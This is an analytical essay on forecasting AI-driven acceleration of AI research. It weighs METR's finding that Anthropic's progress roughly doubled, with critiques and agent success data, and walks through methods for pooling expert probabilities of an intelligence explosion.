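
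### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of merged code, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic held back relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

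The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's reworking of METR's graph, gives the new rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

METR bases its overall conclusion, that the pace on well-specified tasks has about doubled, on more than this index. Its range of 1.3 to 3 times is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only the scatter of the scores around a trend, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

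METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A bottleneck could also halve the pace of research without preventing progress, so the finding does not refute skeptics who expect scarce computing power to cap the speed-up at three or four times.

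### Is the doubling real?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the scores are analysed, with most near 2. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz thinks someone using only public models could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

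Toby Ord has made the best version of this argument, as Luisa Rodriguez reports on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Once the fitted trend includes such a jump, the pace since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times the old one. dprkay tried a similar fit and found a slope after the jump 1.63 times the earlier one, so both estimates still show an acceleration.

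Next year's scores should help show which reading is right. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic's models should gain about 29 points in a year. Ord attributes the same total to a pace of about 21 points a year plus a single jump of about 8 from an increase in model size. If he is right, the models should gain only about 21 points next year, unless the company makes another such increase.

METR also compared Anthropic's models with those of all developers and found an acceleration of 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If it was catching up, its progress should slow somewhat now that it has caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez says Tadepalli ended up convinced.

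The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the result. METR mentions that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 18 points a year instead of 15, 29 points would be a 1.6-fold acceleration.

The index also favours tasks with answers that software can check, and nobody knows whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, also gives reasons why METR may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. In mathematics, for example, Rodriguez notes that progress on benchmarks has not sped up much, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

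The pace of AI progress has already nearly doubled once without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch connects both changes with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

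Epoch AI separately fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. For those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, the second steeper than the first. This fit better than a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper, as we would expect if progress were speeding itself up. On those measures, then, a new method seems to have raised the pace of progress to a higher level, where it stayed.

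METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the doubling at Anthropic is probably separate from this earlier acceleration, unless Anthropic benefited late from the new methods. But a forecaster who sees the pace double can't assume that AI caused it, since one of the last two doublings probably had another main cause.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, played a large part in late 2025 but don't explain why the faster pace has lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI causing the acceleration, which began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One Anthropic researcher said they found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

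If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI is making progress 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. If the pace rose to 1.4 instead, which is Ord's figure for the total, the same 80% share would mean AI is making progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

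In a survey of AI users published in May 2026, METR called survey evidence flawed but useful, because it is cheap and can address questions that are otherwise very hard to study. The survey asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced, since someone who writes code five times as fast may be writing code she would not otherwise have bothered to write. Records of output don't rely on self-report, but they still don't measure value. Kwa (2026) infers from such records that coding agents at least double a researcher's output at Anthropic, which assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him.

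Cotra worked in the other direction, from the company's pace to the productivity of its staff. Her estimate that researchers may be working ten times as fast has three steps:

1. Capability grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses 2 to 3.
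2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally and the second has not sped up, labour must rise by the square of the gain in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months of it, staff need a larger boost just to keep up the new pace. She puts the present figure at perhaps 10.

Cotra notes that her result is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence because her second step squares the first, which magnifies any error. If AI has made algorithms improve only 1.5 times as fast, as Ord's reading roughly implies, the second step gives 2.25 instead of 4 to 9. Her calculation still shows that people who consider a doubling modest may be underestimating how much AI must be helping individual researchers to produce it.

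### Shorter tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because software has to judge whether an answer is right. Most real work, even in computer science, is not so clear-cut. His November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, therefore relied on records of what AI does for the staff of OpenAI and Google.

The latest figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They give the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed by themselves:

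| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed more than half the time at tasks of two to four hours. On METR's benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos had reached a 50% success rate on tasks of about 16 hours by May. The models are different, but a gap of four times or more is too large to ignore and supports Naam's view. So does METR's earlier finding, from March 2026, that many AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be good enough to include in the actual software.

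The change since March supports Naam less. Agents did better at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had at two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at a low but fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's claim that real performance is falling further behind the forecasts could still be true, because it concerns a success rate of 80%. Agents may quickly start to succeed at longer tasks some of the time but take much longer to become reliable at them. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

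Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If people still have to do the jobs agents fail at, they will stay in the process even if the average success rate is high. OpenAI says that people remain central.

Naam's evidence therefore conflicts with METR's less than the titles suggest. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and Anthropic's staff said that AI is speeding up the work mainly as an assistant whose failures people can discard. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but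 they suggest that the researchers find the agents useful.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Benchmarks may therefore soon be less informative about these abilities than they are now.

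### How far each claim should move

A forecaster can turn these findings into likelihood ratios. Hardly anyone now disputes the weakest form of claim 1, that AI speeds up AI research at all, so the table uses a stronger version. The probabilities are rough judgments.

| Finding | Claim | If true | If false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR reports a doubling at Anthropic, mostly due to AI | AI makes progress at a leading company at least 1.5 times as fast | 60% | 10% | 6 |
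| The same | Claim 3 by 2035 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's agents succeed at a third of 4-to-8-hour tasks, up from an eighth | Claim 2 by 2035 | 50% | 35% | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's agents still fail at most of those tasks | Claim 2 by the end of 2027 | 40% | 90% | 0.4 |

The first row would raise a credence from 30% to 72%. Someone who thought AI gave researchers only a slight advantage had good reason to expect little acceleration over eleven weeks of access, or acceleration with some other cause.

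The second row would raise 30% only to 39%, because many skeptics of claim 3 could have expected a doubling too. Suppose AI has just doubled the pace of progress at two companies. At the first, AI has taken over the routine work, and the pace will stay at twice the original until the easy ideas run out. At the second, each improvement in AI brings a larger one, and the pace will rise to 3, 5 and 9 times the original. Their records up to October 2026 could look the same. They differ in whether the pace keeps rising, and one year of scores from a handful of models can't show that reliably.

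The staff's figures also suggest that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this would require each extra point on the capabilities index to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's models have gained very roughly 39 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. If staff are now 12 times as productive, the gain is about 6.6% per point, less than half the threshold. But if algorithms are improving as fast as the highest estimate suggests, the threshold is only about 7%, and Anthropic's gain nearly meets it. This calculation assumes that Anthropic's index and Epoch's have the same scale. It also counts a gain in labour as an equal gain in total research effort, which favours the proponents.

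Rising spending is another reason for caution about claim 3, because a pace that companies can maintain only by spending ever more is not self-sustaining. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. That growth can't continue for long, since after a year it would bring the figure to about $780,000 a day. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. METR has excluded faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but companies can also spend money on staff, experiments and agents.

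A proponent can answer that better AI earns the revenue that funds the spending, so the spending is part of the feedback. That is fair, but the feedback then depends on customers as well as algorithms, and customers' willingness to pay limits its speed.

Cotra's third step implies that if AI's help stopped growing, Anthropic's pace would fall back towards the old one as easy ideas ran out. So if the pace is still double the old one at the end of 2027, and neither computing power nor staff has grown unusually fast, AI's help must have kept growing for another year. That would be stronger evidence for claim 3 than the first doubling was.

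### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed parts of it, including the reasons for the 80% estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

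A forecaster who can't see the evidence has to treat METR's verdict like any other expert opinion. Its value depends on how often METR would reach such a verdict by mistake. That chance is 10% in the table, so the likelihood ratio can be at most 10, even if METR would always detect a real acceleration. A credence of 30% could then rise to at most 81%, however strong the hidden evidence is. This limit wouldn't apply to a forecaster who had read the evidence herself.

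She should also avoid counting the public chart as a second piece of evidence, because METR had already used it. Ord's criticism of the chart should lower her credence only a little because, according to a reply to him by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, the benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic let METR publish but not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is also the view of most, but not all, of the project's staff.

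The redactions probably did not distort the verdict much, since METR was free to publish its main conclusions. A more serious weakness is that METR depended on Anthropic for its data. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff frequently, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR could judge this material independently, but it might not have noticed an error in how Anthropic had recorded the data.

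METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic says. In May 2026 METR reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and its framing, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review and shared a draft of its internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

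METR was equally critical of the August report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

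Both criticisms were that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, so they are better evidence that METR is independent of the company than that it has no bias towards alarm. METR's trial of programmers in early 2025 is better evidence against such a bias. It found that AI had slowed the programmers down, which an organisation that wanted every result to sound alarming would not have published.

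Anthropic has since come closer to METR's view. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report on the speed of its progress. Rodriguez says a later stock-market filing reports that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But Cotra describes that threshold as covering a doubling that the company either observes or expects, and the filing relies partly on Anthropic's expectations for its next models. Anthropic and METR also studied the same data, so their agreement adds much less evidence than a second measurement would.

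The redactions matter most for predicting what happens next. A forecaster can accept METR's verdict on October 2026 without knowing its reasons, but she would need to know what caused the acceleration to judge whether it will continue, or whether OpenAI should expect the same. If AI mainly writes code faster, the gain may level off once coding takes almost no time, but if AI has begun to choose better experiments, the gain may grow much larger.

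The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. A second group of readers with a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of METR, would raise the limit on the likelihood ratio from 10 to 100. The true gain would be smaller, because both groups would be reading numbers that Anthropic had supplied.

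## How should the disagreement become a probability?

Suppose a skeptic puts the probability of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2035 at 2%, and an equally well-informed proponent puts it at 60%. A forecaster who respects both but can give only one number has to average theirs somehow. The plain mean is 31%. She could instead take the *geometric mean* of their odds, which is the square root of the product. The odds are about 0.02 to 1 for the skeptic and 1.5 to 1 for the proponent, so the geometric mean is about 0.175 to 1. That is a probability of 15%, about half the plain mean.

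### Two ways to average

The plain mean suits a case where one person has the right picture of the world, the other has a wrong one, and the forecaster can't tell which is which. She then sees a 50% chance that 2% is the right figure and a 50% chance that 60% is, so her probability is 31%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this method.

The geometric mean of experts' odds works well when the experts study the same kind of evidence but misjudge its strength. If the skeptic's odds are a fifth of what they should be and the proponent's are five times what they should be, the two errors cancel exactly. On large sets of forecasting questions with known answers, the geometric mean has tended to be more accurate than the plain mean.

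Forecasts of claim 2, that AI can do all of AI research, mostly rely on the same benchmarks and company reports, so the geometric mean is a sensible default. For claims 3 and 4, people often disagree about a single fact, such as how well labour can replace computing power. One side may be nearly right and the other badly wrong, so the arithmetic mean is better in those cases.

The plain mean and the geometric mean of odds also respond differently to news. Suppose the skeptic and the proponent both learn of something that is 80% likely if the explosion is coming and 20% likely if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. The skeptic moves from 2% to 8%, and the proponent from 60% to 86%. The geometric mean of odds gives 41% whether the forecaster averages before or after updating on the news. The plain mean gives 47% if she averages the updated figures, but 64% if she updates the old average of 31%.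 To remove this discrepancy, she has to revise the experts' weights as evidence arrives, giving more weight to whoever thought the news more likely. The proponent had thought it 56% likely and the skeptic 21%, so the proponent should now get 73% of the weight, which makes the weighted mean 64%.

The geometric mean has a different flaw. Its probabilities for the parts of a period may not add up to its probability for the whole. Suppose the skeptic splits his 2% equally between the years before 2030 and the years from 2030 to 2035, while the proponent gives 50% to the earlier period and 10% to the later one. The geometric mean gives 9% and 3%, a total of 12%, though it gave 15% for the whole period. The plain mean gives 25.5% and 5.5%, which add up to the 31% it gives for the whole period.

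One overconfident person can also ruin a geometric mean. If the skeptic says one in a million instead of 2%, the mean falls from 15% to 0.1%, and if he says zero, the mean is zero whatever the others say. Events that Tetlock's experts called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, so a forecaster should replace such figures with something like 1% before she averages. She should likewise lower a proponent's 99.9999% to something like 99%.

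The choice of method matters much less when opinions are closer together. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that a runaway feedback loop in software was 10–20% likely over the next three years, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If we use 15% and 55%, the plain mean is 35% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 32%. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty about either man's number.

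Some forecasters also push an average further from 50%, because people who hold different evidence would be more confident if they pooled it. One way is to raise the odds to a power such as 1.73, which would turn 15% into 5%. That makes little sense here, because the experts have mostly read the same reports and one another's essays, so the adjustment would count their shared evidence more than once.

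### Should accurate experts count for more?

Weighting experts equally ignores their records. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their field. Whoever runs the test knows the answers or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The experts with the best scores get the most weight in a weighted arithmetic mean, and those who score too badly get none.

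The score has two parts. The first measures calibration. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of 20 true answers. If they contain only ten, the expert gets almost no weight, however famous, because a calibrated person would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tests. The second part rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be calibrated by saying that next year's best benchmark score will be between 0% and 100%.

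In the opening example, giving the proponent three times as much weight as the skeptic raises the plain mean from 31% to 46%, and the reverse weighting lowers it to 17%. Cooke's method can therefore change the forecast about as much as the choice between the two averages.

Weighting experts by their scores on test questions works only if skill on those questions carries over to the question that matters. Questions about how fast agents' success rates will rise over six months are a reasonable test for claims 1 and 2, but nobody can write twenty questions with known answers about intelligence explosions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's short-run accuracy also had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks. A forecaster could reasonably use unequal weights for claim 2 and nearly equal ones for claim 4.

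### When a minority knows more

Sometimes most people are wrong and a few have the information that would correct them. Drazen Prelec of MIT and his colleagues devised a way to find such cases without knowing anyone's track record. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

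Suppose we ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 60% say yes, and they expect 85% of the crowd to agree. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people get this wrong, so they expect 75% to say yes. On average, the crowd predicts 81% for yes and 19% for no. "No" gets 40%, about twice what the crowd predicted, so the method picks "no" even though most people said yes.

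A survey could ask AI researchers whether progress at a leading company is already at least 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and how many other respondents they expect to say yes. Company staff have seen internal data, and they know that outsiders haven't. If staff say yes but expect few others to, and outsiders hardly consider the possibility, "yes" will be more popular than respondents predicted and will deserve more weight than its share of the vote.

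But a sect could produce the same pattern, because its members know that most people reject their doctrine, while most people don't realize how many believe it. The method assumes that the minority's view comes from better information, which is plausible for questions about present facts that some respondents have seen. Nobody has seen the answer to claim 4, so a surprisingly popular "yes" or "no" might show only that one camp understands the other's opinions better than vice versa. If the question won't resolve until 2035, nobody will know for years whether the method's answer was right. The method also picks an answer without giving a probability.

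### One forecast from start to finish

A forecaster who has studied the arguments can do better than averaging other people's conclusions. The inputs in the following example are illustrative and are meant to be replaced with the reader's own.

The question is whether an intelligence explosion will happen by the end of 2035, if nobody deliberately halts or slows the work. She decides that it resolves "yes" if AI at some company does all the research without people by the end of 2032, the feedback then sustains itself, and within three years a panel of scientists agrees that AI far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. She includes the condition about slowing down because many published forecasts have one. If she later wants an unconditional figure, she must also estimate the chance of a slowdown.

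She estimates the probability of each claim assuming the previous one is true, then applies a likelihood ratio for each argument or piece of evidence.

| Claim | Starting probability | Likelihood ratios | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI speeds up AI research | 99% | None | 99% |
| 2. AI does all of it by the end of 2032 | 40% | Unreliable at long tasks and at judging its own work: 0.7. Progress reported at Anthropic and OpenAI: 2 | 48% |
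| 3. The feedback sustains itself | 60% | Diminishing returns: 0.5. Scarce computing power: 0.6. METR's report: 1.3 | 37% |
| 4. It becomes an explosion within three years | 50% | Must last through many doublings with limited chips: 0.25 | 20% |

For claim 3, 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 0.5, 0.6 and 1.3 gives odds of 0.585 to 1, or 37%. She leaves out complexity theory and the no free lunch theorem because their likelihood ratio is 1. She also leaves out the opinions of the people who made the arguments in the table, because she has already assessed their reasons.

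METR's report appears twice, so she has to divide its effect between the claims. Davidson shows how to do this. He makes a strong update towards AI soon doing all of AI research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion after that. He reaches the moderate update by considering each link in the feedback loop separately. He now thinks a given rise in capability adds much more research labour than he had believed. He is only slightly more confident that extra labour raises total research effort when computing power is scarce, and a bit more confident that extra effort produces better models. He also points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should make a larger update on the link between effort and better models. If progress sped up without much more labour, and other inputs didn't grow unusually fast, research effort must have produced more progress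 than people expected.

Multiplying the four results gives 3.5%.

### Too many cautious steps

That figure is probably too low, even if each number in the table looks reasonable. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and assumed he had an even chance of surviving each. That gave Trump less than a 2% chance of winning the nomination, and he won it. One miss doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable. But a candidate who survives three stages is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fourth should be better than even.

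The forecaster can make the same mistake with recursive self-improvement. Suppose she thinks two kinds of world are equally likely. In the fast world, AI research is easy to automate and extra effort produces good results, so claims 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 76%, 64% and 35%. In the slow world, they have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%. The averages are 48%, 37% and 20%, as in the table. But the chance that all three come true is 17% in the fast world and 0.1% in the slow one, an average of 8.6%. Multiplying that by claim 1's 99% gives 8.5%, more than twice the figure she got before.

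The mistake in the table is at claim 3. If AI does all of the research by 2032, the chance that she is in the fast world rises from 50% to 79%. Her probability for claim 3 should then be about 53%, but she wrote 37% because she was still thinking about the average of the two worlds. To avoid this, she can imagine reading in 2032 that claim 2 has come true and then ask what she would expect next. Using few steps and comparing the product with a direct guess also help.

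Proponents can make the opposite mistake when they list ways around an obstacle. Suppose there are five ways to cope with scarce computing power, each with a 20% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 67%. If all five depend on large experiments that may not be feasible, they could fail together, and the chance could be close to 20%.

### Leaving room for what she can't assess

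Her model might omit something that the skeptics know. Researchers with long experience may have good reasons that they can't put into words, or that she isn't able to follow. She therefore reserves 15% of her forecast for the possibility that the skeptics are right for such reasons, and uses their figure for that share, say 1%. Proponents may also know things that she doesn't, especially those who have seen evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. She reserves 10% for them and uses a figure of 50%. Her own model keeps the other 75%:

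0.75 × 8.5% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.10 × 50% = about 12%.

She uses the plain mean here to allow for the chance that one group is right and she is wrong. Giving skeptics 15% of the weight can lower her forecast by at most 15% of its original value. A smaller weight for proponents can raise it a lot. If she doubled their weight to 20%, at the expense of her own model, the result would be 16%. So she needs a reason for that weight beyond a wish to be fair, and the redacted evidence provides one. If METR or Anthropic published that evidence, she should assess it herself and reduce the proponents' weight.

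The final 12% depends on more than a dozen judgments, and another careful forecaster could end at 4% or 30%. If the two shared their tables instead of only their final numbers, they could see which line causes most of the difference.

### Deciding on updates in advance

People who interpret evidence only after it arrives can usually fit it to what they already believed. A forecaster can prevent this by asking both sides beforehand to estimate how likely each possible observation is. The probabilities in this table are again illustrative.

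| Observation by the end of 2027 | Proponent | Skeptic | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models gain at least 29 points on its capabilities index in 2027, without faster growth in training compute | 70% | 35% | 2 | 0.46 |
| OpenAI's agents complete 80% of research tasks that take people 4 to 8 hours | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| AI chooses and runs most experiments at a leading company, and outside evaluators confirm it | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 |
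| A company's trial finds that extra AI labour without extra chips hardly speeds up research | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 1.19 |

A forecaster can use the ratios to adjust how much weight she gives the two people. If the proponent and the skeptic started with equal weight and Anthropic's models gain 30 points, the proponent should count twice as much as the skeptic. If the gain is only 20 points, the proponent should count less than half as much. The last column matters because a forecaster who would give the proponent more weight after a large gain has to give the proponent less after a small one. She should not multiply all the ratios together, because one improvement in AI could produce several of these observations.

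Todd did part of this in spring 2026, when he asked whether an acceleration had begun. He named five things to watch over the next three months: how long a task Mythos could complete with 80% reliability, whether the next one or two major models would be above the trend, whether Anthropic's revenue would keep its faster pace, whether better estimates of AI's help to researchers would appear, and whether computing power would keep getting more expensive. Listing these in advance made it harder to change the test afterwards. He didn't say how likely each result was both if an acceleration had begun and if it hadn't, so readers still had to decide how much each should count.

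The Forecasting Research Institute has used the full method on another subject. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices do laboratory work in molecular biology. Before the results were in, the Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict them and to record how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk. The Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that participants' estimates of the risk spanned a much narrower range once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. Seeing one another's forecasts may explain some of the narrowing.

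### A pilot on AI research

METR (2025) and the Institute had already tried such questions on recursive self-improvement in a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the experts don't represent AI specialists in general.

The survey's main question was about *effective compute*, a measure that combines larger training runs and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown tenfold a year,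 or a millionfold over the six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then gave the probability they would assign if AI proved better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Such a result would multiply the superforecasters' odds by about 2.5 and remove most of the gap between the groups. In the adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe, one of the best questions would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%.

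If AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, neither group would learn much, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. If experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the two groups might disagree even more. The expert participants said such agreement would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more skeptical.

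The pilot is more useful as a model for writing questions than as a source of probabilities. With only eight experts, one or two people can change a median, and METR found signs that some participants understood the definitions differently. Comparing effective compute across very different models is also hard, so the question relies on an imagined panel of experts who judge how much each model is worth economically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later survey round, with a much larger standing panel, designed to ask whether AI that improves AI would cause an explosion of capabilities.

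The answer to the pilot's main question is yes only if the pace averages three times the 2018–2024 rate over two full years, and the last two-year period that could count begins at the start of 2027. METR's report on Anthropic did not settle the question, because it found that one company's pace had about doubled over one year, measured on a different scale and against a later baseline.

### The revisions of November 2026

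On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update focused on the *superhuman AI researcher*, defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to claim 2. Eli Lifland's median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

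They described METR's report as the largest influence but not the only one. If Lifland had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 20%, moving to 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 4. That is large but not absurd for a report that contradicted his group's model.

Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. Extrapolating AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI leads gave late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also filtered the simulated futures from their existing model, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, as METR's figures imply. The median date in those futures was February 2027, and it was later when they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

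These dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they rely on much of the same information from Anthropic. A further weakness of filtering the model is that it relies on unusual simulated futures. Even in Kokotajlo's version, such a speed-up had a probability below 4%, so the filter discards at least 96 of every 100 futures. If a model's best guesses were wrong, its rare cases may be wrong too. The authors looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

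The filter also treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 70% if the 1.7-fold figure is right, and 25% if the true figure is nearer 1.2. If she is 60% confident in the higher figure, her forecast should be 52%. METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine the evidence, so she should hesitate to use 70%.

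Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revision was right but overdue. He asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say, given what the companies had already told them. He concluded that anyone who made a major update had made a mistake earlier.

This doesn't always follow, since even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised and should then update a lot. But his question leads to a useful test. Suppose a forecaster thought in October that METR was 70% likely to report a doubling, and that she would move her forecast to 60% if it did and 20% if it didn't. Her October forecast should already have been 48%, because 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If it was 25%, she hadn't fully accounted for the doubling she already expected.

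Lifland and his colleagues pass this test, because they did not expect the result. The better criticism is that their expectation was too low. In August, the AI Futures Project had said it was somewhat more confident in its timelines because its model and evidence had improved. But after Anthropic's public estimate of at least 1.5-fold, a forecaster who thought the company even moderately trustworthy could hardly have kept the chance of 1.7-fold below 4%.

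Mowshowitz also worried that some people had now gone too far. In his later post on the revisions, he put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people updated too quickly. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but became less comfortable with them as he thought further. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a cause, but not in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably increased its computing power for experiments, because more productive researchers make better use of it. He calculates that doubling the usual growth in this computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He also infers from OpenAI's survey that AI makes researchers there only about 1.3 times as fast,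 which would add another 10–12% to the pace of progress. Together, the two effects would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, which matches Toby Ord's lower reading of the acceleration. Tadepalli expects AI's true effect to be higher than this, but not by much.

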